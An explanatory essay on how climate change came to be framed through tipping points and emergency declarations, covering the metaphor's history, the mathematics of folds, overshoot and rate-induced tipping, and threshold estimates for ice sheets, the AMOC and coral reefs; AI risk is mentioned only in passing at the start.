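# Tipping points and emergency declarations: how climate change was framed as imminent, and how AI risk compares

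## How a slow problem comes to be presented as an emergency

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth and the resulting shifts in weather, ice and sea level. People cause most of it by burning coal, oil and gas, which adds carbon dioxide to the air faster than oceans and plants can absorb it. The warming builds up over decades, and no single year marks the point at which it becomes dangerous. Since the early 2000s, scientists, campaigners and governments have mainly used two devices to make this slow problem feel urgent. One is the warning of a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system reorganises through its own feedbacks, often abruptly or irreversibly. The other is the climate emergency declaration, a formal statement by a government or parliament that climate change is an emergency, usually without emergency powers. Both are forms of imminence framing, which presents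 a slow or distant problem so that the time left to act appears short. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) make similar claims, that its development has points of no return and that humans may lose control of it.

### Why gradual harm struggles for attention

In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) cite a rule from social psychology that people are most likely to act in advance against a threat they see as fairly certain and close to them in place and time. Climate change meets none of these conditions well. Carbon dioxide from one chimney mixes into the whole atmosphere, so nobody can trace a flood to a particular polluter. Much of the damage will fall on people who live elsewhere or are not yet born. Scientists also give ranges when the public would like a single forecast.

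Delay is also easier to justify when the damage grows smoothly. If each extra tenth of a degree does slightly more damage than the one before, one more year of delay is never a catastrophe, and people can use the same excuse the next year.

*The tipping point trend in climate change communication* (Russill and Nyssa, 2009) recounts the sociologist Sheldon Ungar's view that the hole in the ozone layer fitted the public's idea of a "hot crisis", and that this sped up the response. On that view, people will pay attention to climate change to the extent that it can be made to look like a hot crisis too.

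Framing can make a slow problem look like an emergency. A frame emphasises some features of an issue over others, and so suggests what kind of problem it is and what would count as a response. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a diagram known as the "burning embers", in which the colours deepen as warming increases. The NASA climatologist James Hansen criticised this frame in *Is There Still Time to Avoid ‘Dangerous Anthropogenic Interference’ with Global Climate?* (2005), calling the embers "a fuzzy concept that discourages action". He wanted the audience to see a clear threshold. Much of the same evidence could support a picture of either gradual or abrupt danger, so whoever presented it had to choose between them.

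The geographer Mike Hulme argues in *Metaphors* that the metaphors of climate science "cannot be discovered, only chosen", and that those who choose them should answer for the consequences. That seems right, though it does not imply that they are dishonest, since nobody can present a complicated subject without some frame. A frame should be judged on both its accuracy and its effect on the people who hear it, and the two judgments may differ.

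### Severe, urgent, imminent, irreversible

Warnings about the climate often merge four claims, each of which can be true without the others. A harm is severe if it is large, imminent if it will arrive soon, and irreversible if nobody can undo it on a time scale that matters to the people who suffer it. The fourth claim is about the response, which is urgent if waiting would make it fail or become much more costly.

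Climate threats differ in how imminent, severe and irreversible they are. A heatwave forecast for next week is imminent and perhaps severe, but it will pass. The loss of summer sea ice in the Arctic would wreck habitats and the way of life of indigenous peoples, but even Hansen, who warned of a tipping point there, added that it was "not a runaway feedback or instability". The melting of a large ice sheet is severe and, for practical purposes, irreversible, but it takes centuries. Kopp and colleagues point out that pace also affects severity, because people can adapt far more easily to several metres of sea-level rise over many centuries than over one or two.

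Most of the confusion comes from treating "urgent" and "imminent" as the same thing. A harm can be distant while the last chance to prevent it is near. A pilot crossing an ocean passes the point of no return when there is no longer enough fuel to fly back, hours before the tanks are empty. Similarly, the point of no return for a climate harm is the last moment when action can still prevent it, which may come long before the harm.

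In his lecture, Hansen estimated that by 2003 human and natural influences together were adding 1.85 watts per square metre to the Earth's energy budget, relative to 1880. The planet had already warmed by about 0.7 °C, and because a warmer planet radiates more heat to space, that warming had offset 1 watt of the 1.85. The other 0.85 watts had yet to take effect. Hansen put the climate's sensitivity at about three quarters of a degree per watt, so another 0.6 °C or so was "in the pipeline" even if these influences grew no stronger. He concluded that people have to act well before warming reaches the level they consider dangerous.

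Hansen then added a second, economic delay, because power stations run for decades. He argued that if the United States, China and India built the coal plants they were planning, it would be impractical within ten years to keep further warming under 1 °C. The harm that worried him most was a rise in sea level that might eventually reach about 25 metres. Most of that rise was centuries away, but he thought the last chance to avoid it would be gone in about a decade.

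Earlier the same year, Hansen (2005) had asked in *A slippery slope* whether the inertia of ice sheets, which protects coasts now, might later make disaster practically impossible to avoid once the ice has begun to move. If so, anyone who waits for visible harm will have waited too long. But a listener who takes "ten years left to act" to mean "disaster in ten years" has misunderstood the claim, and their version of it will look false in the eleventh year.

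### Thresholds, deadlines and declarations

Imminence framing adds a threshold, a deadline or a declaration to a problem that otherwise worsens smoothly. A threshold is a level of warming at which a little more warming becomes more than a little worse. A deadline is a date for reaching that level, or a limit that negotiators have chosen, and is usually estimated by assuming that emissions continue at the present rate. A declaration is a public authority's announcement that the emergency has already begun. These devices are easy to combine. Hansen used a threshold and a deadline in the same lecture, and many of the later declarations cite both.

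Scholars of international politics use the term "securitisation" for the strongest version of this, in which someone presents an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Kopp and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which science establishes that warming beyond exactly 1.50 °C would commit the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets to collapse. A government might then invoke the emergency to justify spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, a step that few publics would otherwise accept. They deny that science has found any such exact threshold. The audience's acceptance is essential to the definition, so a parliament that declares an emergency and then carries on with ordinary legislation is using the language of securitisation without doing most of what the term describes.

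Sometimes a slow problem needs no framing, because a sudden, visible harm draws attention to it and opens a chance for policy change. Such a harm is called a focusing event. Grist gives the example of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012. Afterwards, the city committed extensive resources to climate adaptation. The opening tends to be short, which favours people who already have a remedy prepared. For some problems, focusing events also come too late. An ice sheet may pass its threshold without any visible change, so people who worry about thresholds have relied on words and diagrams.

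### How "tipping point" entered climate language

The phrase "tipping point" comes from the study of American cities. In 1957 the political scientist Morton Grodzins described neighbourhoods that "tipped" from mostly white to mostly Black once the non-white share of residents passed a certain level. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled the process in 1971. In such a model, each household reacts to its neighbours, so each departure gives the next household more reason to leave, and a modest initial change can empty a street of its former residents. Kopp and colleagues note that researchers have since disputed the model on empirical grounds, even for American neighbourhoods. Mathematicians and ecologists took up the phrase from the 1970s onwards, according to *Tipping Points and Climate Change* (2018), a study of how the metaphor moved between science and newspapers.

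Most people learned of tipping points through the journalist Malcolm Gladwell's 2000 bestseller, *The Tipping Point*. Gladwell argued that ideas, fashions and crimes spread like epidemics, and that past a threshold they spread by themselves. His main example was the fall of crime in New York, which he credited partly to small measures such as removing graffiti and policing subway turnstiles. He drew the hopeful lesson that a slight push in the right place can change a whole society.

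Climate scientists already had the corresponding idea, which they called "abrupt climate change" or "critical thresholds", but they lacked a phrase that the public would remember. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a review of the field, credits Wallace Broecker with a pioneering role in the hypothesis that the climate can reorganise rapidly, particularly through disturbance of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries heat northward in the Atlantic.

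*Tipping Points and Climate Change* reports that Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, founder of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tried out several terms, including "switch-and-choke points" and "large scale discontinuities", and that a BBC reporter who interviewed him in Stockholm in 2004 picked up "tipping point". In October 2005 Schellnhuber, Hermann Held and the British earth-system scientist Timothy Lenton held a workshop on the subject at the British Embassy in Berlin, which Lenton describes in ENN's *Tipping Points In Earth System, Not Always Smooth*. It is less clear who first used the phrase in an academic article on climate. Making Science Public's *Tipping point* (2022) reports a database search whose earliest result is a sociologist's 2004 article about cars, followed by a 2005 article on the tundra. Russill and Nyssa credit a 2005 paper on Arctic sea ice with the first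 use in climate research.

Hansen made the phrase "tipping point" famous as a climate metaphor, though he did not introduce it. He had already tried the metaphors of a slippery slope, a Faustian bargain and a time bomb. On 6 December 2005 he told the American Geophysical Union in San Francisco that "we are on the precipice of climate system tipping points", and that there was no redemption beyond them. Within two months the warning was on the front page of the *Washington Post*. Russill and Nyssa counted 222 articles in leading British newspapers and 108 in American ones that applied the phrase to climate change up to the end of 2007. They found only three research papers on climate tipping points from before 2007, all about Arctic sea ice.

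The idea therefore spread in public well ahead of the research, and people soon confused it with related ideas. In July 2006 Gavin Schmidt, a NASA colleague of Hansen's, distinguished tipping points from runaway warming in a post on RealClimate (2006), a blog by climate scientists. He explained that the Earth's climate has many feedbacks that amplify a change, but each round adds less than the one before, so the total stays finite.

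### What the scientists meant the phrase to do

The scientists who adopted the term "tipping point" openly hoped to influence policy. When an anonymous referee questioned it in one of Hansen's papers in 2007, Hansen replied that earlier researchers had used it, that it agreed with the paper's findings, and that it was effective with the public. In the reply, which Russill and Nyssa reproduce, he wrote that the phrase conveyed features of climate change that had hindered "public appreciation of the urgency of addressing human-caused global warming".

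Later that year he testified against a proposed coal plant before a regulator in Iowa, and used "tipping point" in both senses. He argued that the emissions from even one plant could help push an ice sheet past its tipping point, which is hard to take literally because one plant makes almost no difference to global temperature. He also argued that a refusal by Iowa could itself "be a tipping point, leading in a new direction", which is Gladwell's sense of the term.

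In *Tipping the scales* (2007), Lenton and Schellnhuber used both senses of tipping in a programme for governments. They wrote that climate policy had to "induce a socioeconomic tipping to a low or no-carbon economy" to keep the climate from tipping (quoted in *Tipping Points and Climate Change*). They also proposed a test by which decision-makers could exclude any strategy that clearly failed to avert the risk of reaching a tipping point.

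In 2008 Lenton, Held and colleagues gave the metaphor a technical form in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*. They coined "tipping element" for a large part of the Earth system, such as an ice sheet, that may have a tipping point, and listed the few elements they judged "policy-relevant". They based the list on the Berlin workshop, which 36 scientists attended, and on a survey of 52 experts. In a Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research release of the same title, the researchers explained their motive by saying that smooth projections may lull society into "a false sense of security". The paper, as Kopp and colleagues quote it, justified the review by "increasing political demand to define and justify binding temperature targets", and admitted in the same passage that few tipping points had been convincingly established.

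Critics, including Hulme and the editors of *Nature*, objected to the phrase from the start because they feared alarmism and fatalism. But a scientist can choose a phrase for its effect and still use it to describe something real. Hansen told his referee that the concept was valid, and Lenton has since told Grist that tipping points "are real and are well established". The wish to have an effect explains why the phrase spread so fast, and why researchers looked hardest for thresholds that a government might care about. Physics and observation are still needed to determine which parts of the climate have thresholds, and at what temperatures.

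### From the metaphor to the declarations

The language took about a decade to pass from scientists to public authorities:

- In 2007 the IPCC published its fourth assessment report, which did not use the term "tipping point". A year later a reporter for *Science* judged that the term had entered the mainstream of climate research.
- In 2011, shortly before a climate conference in Durban, newspapers cited a United Nations report to the effect that the emission cuts on offer would not avoid "the tipping point" into dangerous climate change. The phrase now stood for the danger as a whole, where Lenton had meant particular ice sheets, forests and currents.
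- In 2014 the American Secretary of State, John Kerry, warned of "a tipping point of no return", as *Tipping Points and Climate Change* records.
- In December 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, with its aims of holding warming well below 2 °C and trying for 1.5 °C.
- In December 2016 Darebin, a municipality in Melbourne, became the first local government to declare a climate emergency.
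- In October 2018 the IPCC published its special report on 1.5 °C, from which campaigners and newspapers drew the deadline of "twelve years".
- In May 2019 the British House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and in November the European Parliament did the same.

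## What a tipping point is in a physical system

By the time parliaments were declaring emergencies, "tipping point" could mean almost any serious climate danger. In the mathematics of physical systems it has a narrower meaning, and one short equation is enough to show most of it:

dx/dt = F + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, such as the strength of an ocean current, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. F is the forcing, an outside push such as warming. The term x is an amplifying feedback, which moves the system further in the direction it has already moved. The term −x³ is a restraint, weak near zero and strong far from it, so every change eventually stops. The equation leaves out nearly everything about any real current or ice sheet, but researchers use equations like it because many complicated systems behave the same way near a threshold.

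### Two stable states and a fold

When F = 0, the system is at rest where x − x³ = 0, which is at x = −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable. At x = −0.9 the equation gives a speed of −0.171, and at x = −1.1 a speed of +0.231, so the system moves back towards −1 from either side. The same is true around 1. The state at 0 is unstable, like a hilltop between two valleys. At x = 0.1 the speed is +0.099, which carries the system away from 0 and up to 1. The state at 0 therefore separates the starting points that lead to −1 from those that lead to 1.

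If the system starts in the lower valley and F rises slowly, the lower resting state moves up from −1 while the hilltop moves down from 0. They merge and vanish at x ≈ −0.577, when F reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states. Only the upper state, at about 1.155, remains. Raising F from 0 to 0.385 moves the system by 0.42, but a tiny further increase moves it by 1.73, to the upper state.

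Lowering F slightly does not reverse the change. At F = 0.38 the lower resting state exists again, but the system stays in the upper one. It returns only when F falls below −0.385, where the upper state disappears. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Reversing the change requires lowering F by 0.77, even though a tiny increase triggered it.

Full climate models contain many restraining feedbacks that an equation like this omits, so for a long time it was unclear whether they would behave similarly. *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model* (2023) reports a full hysteresis simulation of the AMOC in the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a climate model with about ten million variables. This is only one model, but it shows that hysteresis is not just an artefact of simple equations.

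### Why crossing a threshold need not look abrupt

The fold determines how far the system will go, but not how fast. Suppose that F rises above the fold by an amount r and stays there. Near the old resting place, the equation becomes approximately dy/dt = r + √3·y², where y is the distance from −0.577. At y = 0 the speed is just r, so when r is small the system moves slowly past the point where the resting state used to be.

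The passage takes about π/√(√3·r) time units. For r = 0.01 that is about 24 units, and for r = 0.04 about 12, so going four times as far past the threshold only halves the delay. By comparison, at F = 0 the system recovers most of the way from a small disturbance within one unit. If r = 0.01 and the system starts at −0.577, it reaches only about −0.52 after five units. That is roughly 3 per cent of the distance it will eventually cover, so someone watching x would have little reason to think anything had happened.

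A unit of time might be days for a monsoon and centuries for an ice sheet. If one unit were a century, the passage at r = 0.01 would take about 2,400 years. An ice sheet has the required kind of feedback, because its surface sinks into warmer air as it melts. It could therefore cross its threshold in a year that seemed ordinary and then lose its ice over millennia.

*Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the delay between crossing a threshold and tipping with two imaginary systems that share a threshold of 2 °C. Steady warming crosses that level in year 50. The fast system tips almost at once, while the slow one stays near its old state until warming has passed 2.5 °C and finishes tipping only around year 100. Someone who took the sharpest bend in the slow system's record as the threshold would put it much too high.

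### Why a brief overshoot can be safe

The delay also leaves time to prevent tipping by lowering F. If F drops below 0.385 while the system is still moving slowly, the lower resting state and the hilltop reappear. A system that has not yet passed the hilltop then rolls back to the lower resting state. The hilltop moves from −0.52 at F = 0.38 to 0 at F = 0, so a larger reduction in F can rescue a system that has drifted further.

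Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, turned this into a rule. Suppose the forcing rises past the fold, peaks at a height R above it and comes back down along a parabola, having spent a time t above the threshold. If the forcing changes slowly enough, the system avoids tipping as long as

d·R·t² ≤ 16

The quantity d is the system's squared recovery rate divided by its distance from the threshold, measured just below the threshold. A system that recovers quickly has a large d and so a small margin. For the equation above, d is 4√3, or about 6.9. An overshoot that peaks at 0.01 is safe for up to about 15 units, and one that peaks at 0.04 is safe for up to about 7.6.

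They tested the rule on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which rain over land releases heat, the heat strengthens the winds off the ocean, and the winds bring more rain. If the planet's albedo (the share of sunlight it reflects) rises slowly from today's 0.47 past a threshold of about 0.53, the monsoon shuts down. But the monsoon survived when albedo exceeded the threshold by 0.01 for 8 of the model's time units, and by 0.02 for 11 units. It collapsed when albedo exceeded the threshold by 0.03 for 13.3 units. Under the rule, the boundary lies between these cases, at an overshoot of about 0.027 for 12.7 units.

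According to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024), the rule holds for shallow overshoots but overestimates how long large ones can safely last. As the peak gets higher, the safe time shrinks faster than the rule predicts.

The 2021 paper applied the theory to simple models of four parts of the climate. For the AMOC, it assumed a threshold of 4 °C and compared two overshoots. In the first, warming exceeded the threshold by 1 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, and the circulation fell from 9 to 2 sverdrups (Sv, each a million cubic metres of water per second). In the second, warming exceeded the threshold by 2 °C but settled within 1,150 years, and the circulation weakened and then recovered. An ice cap with a threshold of 2 °C survived a peak of 3 °C if warming returned to 1.5 °C within 400 years. The Amazon forest and the monsoon respond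 much faster, and could tolerate an overshoot only for decades or even years.

The point of no return for a slow system therefore lies beyond its threshold. Ritchie and colleagues say that how far beyond depends on three things: how slowly the system responds, how fast people can bring the temperature down after an overshoot, and the level at which the temperature finally settles. Cooling fast enough may be the hardest condition to meet, since they concede that available technology may not be able to do it.

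*Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025) applies the same approach to a longer list of tipping elements, using published estimates of each one's threshold and time scale. If warming peaked at 2 °C but stayed above 1.5 °C for only a century, two to four elements would probably tip, compared with four to seven if it stabilised at 2 °C. The Greenland ice sheet would not tip until the overshoot had lasted more than 10,000 years. That margin is far wider than in the 2021 ice-cap model, which suggests that the principle is better supported than any particular number. Both papers assume that each element has a simple fold, and neither models how one element's collapse might push another over its threshold.

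Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) reports two responses to this result. Peter Cox, who co-wrote the study, took it to mean that slowing and reversing climate change is always worthwhile, even after a threshold has been crossed. Steven Lade, another researcher, feared that people would read it as permission to do nothing "for a century or more yet". Cox's reading fits the mathematics better than the one Lade feared, because every year of delay uses up some of the margin, and the fast elements have hardly any.

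### Tipping by bifurcation, by noise and by speed

So far the system has tipped because F crossed a fold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this from two other mechanisms and adds that a real event may combine the mechanisms.

Bifurcation-induced tipping happens when a changing condition destabilizes a system's current state. The collapse of the AMOC in the CESM climate model seems to be an example. *A saddle-node bifurcation may be causing the AMOC collapse* (van Westen, Vanderborght and Dijkstra, 2025) studies a collapse in which the freshwater input changed while greenhouse gases stayed at their pre-industrial level, and argues that it fits the classical picture of a fold.

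In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations push the system over the boundary while its resting state is still stable. The fold equation shows why this becomes easier near a threshold. At F = 0 the resting state is a full unit from the hilltop, but at F = 0.38 the gap is only about 0.11, so a much smaller fluctuation is enough. Ashwin and colleagues give the physical example of a simple model of the Earth's energy balance with a warm state and a cold one, in which weather supplies the fluctuations. According to *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020), the model includes the ice-albedo feedback, by which a cold planet grows more ice, reflects more sunlight and so stays cold. The climate in the model switches states about once in 100,000 years, which matches the observed average, but the model does not explain why the real transitions come so regularly.

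Noise also means there may be no single temperature at which a system tips. In Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points*, Gerrit Lohmann of the Alfred Wegener Institute, a polar research centre, prefers to speak of "critical ranges" because weather and chance can make a system tip sooner or later.

Rate-induced tipping is the least intuitive kind, because the system can tip when the forcing changes too fast, even if the forcing never reaches a critical level. Ashwin and colleagues use the equation dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, where μ is a positive constant and the forcing λ rises at a steady rate r. The system has a stable resting state for every fixed value of λ, so no value of λ is a threshold. But as λ rises, the resting state moves down at speed r, and the system has to follow it. The right-hand side is never below −μ, so the system cannot move down faster than μ. If r is greater than μ, the system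 falls behind, crosses the unstable state that bounds the region of recovery, and never returns.

The AMOC may be able to tip this way too. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, argue that a single warming threshold for its collapse may not be meaningful, because its stability depends on the rate of change and on the background climate. In two CESM runs started from the same state, the circulation survived when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year and collapsed when it rose by 2.5. If that holds for the real ocean, governments would need to limit the pace of warming as well as the total to protect the current.

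### Why the IPCC's definition is hedged

The IPCC's latest assessment report describes a tipping point as a critical threshold past which a system changes its organisation, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The word "often" is needed because a melting ice sheet may reorganise over thousands of years, which is not abrupt on a human timescale, and because some large, disproportionate changes are reversible. For example, dropping the amplifying term x from the fold equation leaves dx/dt = F − x³, which has a single resting state at the cube root of F. Moving F from −0.001 to 0.001 shifts that state from −0.1 to 0.1, a hundred times as far, but moving F back reverses the shift. The loss of Arctic sea ice may be reversible in this way, and researchers disagree about whether the ice should be classed as a tipping element.

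In the June 2026 preprint *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra argue that the hedge prevents the definition from distinguishing tipping from other kinds of change. A sudden jump in the forcing can produce an abrupt response in a system with no threshold. Such a system can also look irreversible, because inertia makes it lag behind the forcing as the forcing rises and again as it falls. Whether a change counts as abrupt also depends on the time scale used for comparison. Ice sheets are losing mass quickly compared with their own history, but slowly compared with the rise in greenhouse gases.

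They also object that "tipping point" has drifted from meaning a threshold to meaning an event. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* describes a tipping point as something that "occurs". The distinction matters because, given the delay described above, a system can cross the threshold long before the event, or cross it briefly and have no event. Börner and Dijkstra warn that the concept could lose its standing as catastrophe theory did. That theory, a mathematical account of sudden change, was fashionable in the 1970s but fell out of favor after people applied it too loosely.

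To solve this problem, they propose defining a tipping event as a lasting transition in which the system responds out of proportion to what drives it, because a feedback amplifies the change. The transition need not be abrupt or irreversible, and researchers can apply the definition without knowing the system's resting states, which nobody knows for most real systems.

### A test for tipping, and its referees

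To apply the definition, Börner and Dijkstra compare the system with an imaginary linear one, which responds in proportion to the forcing after some delay. The simplest version is

m·dx/dt = −(x − x*) + β·F(t)

where x* is the resting state without forcing, β is the sensitivity to forcing and m represents inertia. A researcher fits this null model to the record and measures the gap between its prediction and what the system did. In a case of tipping, the gap is small at first, grows during the transition and stays large afterwards, while a null model refitted around the new state works again. The researcher also has to trace the departure to a particular amplifying feedback.

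They first tried this on a small artificial system that could tip by bifurcation, noise or speed. In the runs that tipped, the gap grew and never closed. In a run with a brief overshoot, it widened for a while and then shrank back to zero, so the test correctly classified it as not tipping.

The AMOC in CESM was harder to test because its strength can oscillate, so the null model had to oscillate too. With a modest background input of fresh water (0.18 Sv), a null model with a time scale of about 41 years roughly reproduced the AMOC's weakening and recovery under an intermediate-emissions scenario. Under a high-emissions scenario, the same null model underestimated the weakening by more than 5 Sv, and the AMOC settled into a much weaker state. Börner and Dijkstra attribute the difference to the salt-advection feedback, in which a weaker current carries less salt northward, the northern water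 becomes less dense and sinks less readily, and the current weakens further.

The 41-year null model failed when the input of fresh water was larger (0.45 Sv). In these runs the AMOC tended to weaken when carbon dioxide rose quickly but could strengthen when it rose over many centuries, and no model that oscillated over decades could reproduce both responses. Börner and Dijkstra replaced it with a model that had a time scale of about 224 years, which classified all four runs correctly. The AMOC had tipped under the intermediate-emissions scenario and the fast rise of 2.5 parts per million a year, but not under a low-emissions scenario or the slow rise of 0.5 parts per million a year.

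Two anonymous referees commented on *To tip or not to tip* (2026) in the journal's discussion. The first, in July, had almost no criticisms. The second, in September, found the definition clear and robust but had doubts about the test. Börner and Dijkstra had rejected their first null model for the 0.45 Sv runs because it classed a run as tipping when it plainly had not tipped. The referee concluded that they had needed to know the answer to choose the model, and asked whether the test could classify a case where nobody knew the answer. The same referee wanted more on how to identify the responsible feedback in a real system, where nobody can draw the valleys and hilltops. A revised, peer-reviewed version has since appeared.

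The circularity objection seems right, at least for the AMOC. Four runs that the researchers could already sort by eye show that the definition can be made precise, but not that the test would work on an ambiguous record from the real ocean.

The test also works only in retrospect, because the new regime has to last at least as long as the transition did. The second referee thought this too lenient for fast changes, where five or ten more years of data might prove little. But if an ice sheet took 2,000 years to collapse, the test could not confirm that it had tipped until another 2,000 years had passed. A government that wants to act beforehand has to rely on estimates of where the threshold lies.

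## How well climate thresholds are known

Researchers estimate thresholds from past climates, computer models and statistical signs that a system is losing stability. Because these sources often disagree, experts have to judge how much weight each deserves. Some of the resulting estimates are better supported than others. For the West Antarctic ice sheet, evidence from past climates, models and observations points to a fairly low threshold, while the plausible range for the AMOC's threshold covers most of the warming anyone expects.

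### What each kind of evidence can show

Past climates show that a change is possible and roughly how warm the planet was when it happened. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* that the Greenland ice sheet probably collapsed during MIS-11, a long warm period when the planet was more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. But evidence of an eventual collapse cannot show whether the ice would survive a few warm centuries. The temperature at which an ice sheet forms is also a poor guide to the temperature at which it disappears. Ice seems to cover Greenland fully only when warming is below about 0.3 to 0.5 °C, but because of hysteresis an existing sheet can persist in a warmer climate.

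Researchers can run a climate model over the same century many times, with and without a particular process, but the results depend on what the model includes. In three models, Greenland's threshold was about 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7 °C. A fourth, which coupled the ice sheet to the atmosphere, had no threshold for complete collapse, although some of the loss became irreversible at about 2 to 2.5 °C.

Early warnings come from how a system fluctuates. Near a fold, it recovers more slowly from each disturbance, which is called critical slowing down. In the fold equation, the recovery rate drops from 2 at F = 0 to about 0.19 at F = 0.38, so the same random disturbances produce roughly ten times the variance. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation). These trends can be a sign that a system is becoming less stable, but they do not by themselves give the temperature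 at which it will tip. They also work only if the system approaches its threshold slowly, since a sudden shock can tip it without warning.

Researchers have to combine conflicting results into a single threshold estimate. For Greenland, Armstrong McKay and colleagues chose 1.5 °C, with a range of 0.8 to 3.0 °C, and expressed high confidence in it. The IPCC had assessed much the same literature a year earlier and found only limited evidence for irreversible loss of the ice sheet below 3 °C. It also listed up to 15 candidate tipping elements without stating their temperature thresholds. The two groups disagreed about how much weight to give one model that showed no threshold against several that did.

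### The 2022 reassessment

Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the research published since the first list of tipping elements in 2008. They identified nine "core" elements, which affect the whole Earth system, and seven regional ones, which matter greatly to people or are unique. The table lists seven of the sixteen. The last column gives the researchers' confidence in each threshold, based on how robust and consistent they judged the evidence to be.

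| Element | Central estimate (°C) | Range (°C) | Time to tip (years) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 | 0.8–3.0 | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) | High |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 | 1.0–3.0 | 2,000 (500–13,000) | High |
| Low-latitude coral reefs | 1.5 | 1.0–2.0 | About 10 | High |
| Labrador and Irminger Sea convection | 1.8 | 1.1–3.8 | 10 (5–50) | High |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 | 2.0–6.0 | 100 (50–200) | Low |
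| AMOC | 4.0 | 1.4–8.0 | 50 (15–300) | Low |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 | 4.5–8.7 | 20 (10–100) | High |

The researchers call tipping "possible" once warming passes the bottom of a range and "likely" once it passes the central estimate. The IPCC uses "likely" more strictly, to mean a probability of about two thirds or more. In their 2025 paper on overshoot, Ritchie and colleagues treated each of these central estimates as the point at which the odds of tipping are even.

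Estimates of the warming at which the AMOC would collapse range from roughly the present level to far above anything expected this century. The lower end comes from three runs of a single model, in which the circulation collapsed at 1.4 to 1.9 °C. It collapsed at 2.2 to 2.5 °C in two runs of another model and declined gradually in the rest. The IPCC has judged that such models tend to make the AMOC unrealistically stable, so the gradual declines are only weak evidence of safety. After fourteen years of research, the range is more than three times as wide as the 3.5 to 5.5 °C given in the 2008 list.

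The paper's findings do not support treating 1.5 °C as a boundary, although its title makes it sound like one. The central estimates for the two ice sheets, coral reefs and abrupt permafrost thaw are all about 1.5 °C, but their ranges begin at 0.8 to 1.0 °C and end at 2.0 to 3.0 °C. When the paper appeared, the planet had already warmed by about 1.1 °C, which is within the ranges of five tipping elements. By the researchers' own definition of "possible", the title would have been just as true with 1.1 °C in it. They suggest that limiting warming to about 1 °C would keep the risk lowest. Governments negotiated the 1.5 °C limit, and passing it raises the odds of tipping much as passing 1.4 or 1.6 °C does.

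### Coral reefs and the first declared crossing

In October 2025 the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by the University of Exeter with contributions from 160 scientists, reported that warm-water coral reefs were passing their tipping point. Perry (2025), in *World's coral reefs crossing survival limit*, quotes Tim Lenton, who led the work, as saying "we're now almost certain that we crossed one of those tipping points". According to a summary by the National Oceanography Centre (2025), the central estimate for the reefs' tipping point is 1.2 °C of warming, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C, and the planet has warmed by about 1.4 °C.

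Whether the reefs have crossed their threshold depends on which estimate one uses. In 2022 Lenton and his co-authors put the central estimate at 1.5 °C and the top of the range at 2.0 °C. By those figures, a crossing was still only possible in 2025. The lower figures rest mainly on expert assessments. *Considerations for determining warm-water coral reef tipping points* supports the 1.2 °C estimate with a 2018 assessment that reefs face a very high risk at that level, and that most evidence suggests coral-dominated ecosystems will not exist above it. For 1.0 °C, it cites the finding that mass bleaching, in which heat-stressed corals expel the algae that feed them, follows when water stays 1 °C above its usual summer maximum for four to six weeks. That finding concerns local water over a few weeks, so deriving a threshold for global average temperature from it requires a further step.

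Warming had already passed 1.2 °C by the time of the group's previous report in 2023, but that report declared no crossing. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, explain what changed. Warming exceeded 1.5 °C in 2024, and they expected the long-term average to reach that level within a decade. A global bleaching event from 2023 to 2025 had also exposed more than 80 per cent of reefs to bleaching-level heat. Their wording is softer than Lenton's. They describe the loss as a process, add that "we're not saying everything is now lost", and think reefs could survive at a meaningful scale if warming soon returned below 1.2 °C. Nobody had measured when a particular feedback took over, so the announcement was a judgement that the reefs' decline was severe and that temperatures were unlikely to fall in time.

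Some experts questioned the claim in The Guardian's *Planet’s 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached, report says*. The coral scientist Peter Mumby accepted that reefs are declining, but told the newspaper that some might stay viable even at 2 °C. Field studies give this view some support. *Insights Into Ecology, Evolution and Global Change Responses From Very Long‐Term Studies* describes reefs in the inner Seychelles that suffered two mass bleachings about 20 years apart. After the first, some reefs recovered while seaweed took over others. The recovered reefs resisted the second bleaching better and recovered from it faster, and one of the seaweed-covered reefs returned to coral.

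These reefs show that local losses can be reversible, but not that most reefs would recover. They had two decades between heatwaves, and a warmer ocean is likely to allow less time. A bigger problem for a global threshold is that each reef has its own. Armstrong McKay and colleagues count reefs as a tipping element only because many of them bleach at about the same time across regions 1,000 kilometres wide. According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, most recorded shifts on reefs follow an acute event such as a heatwave, storm or disease outbreak. A figure of 1.2 °C is therefore best read as shorthand for the warming at which damaging heatwaves come too often for most reefs. Mumby and the report's contributors disagree more about that level, and about how far corals can adapt, than about whether reefs are in decline.

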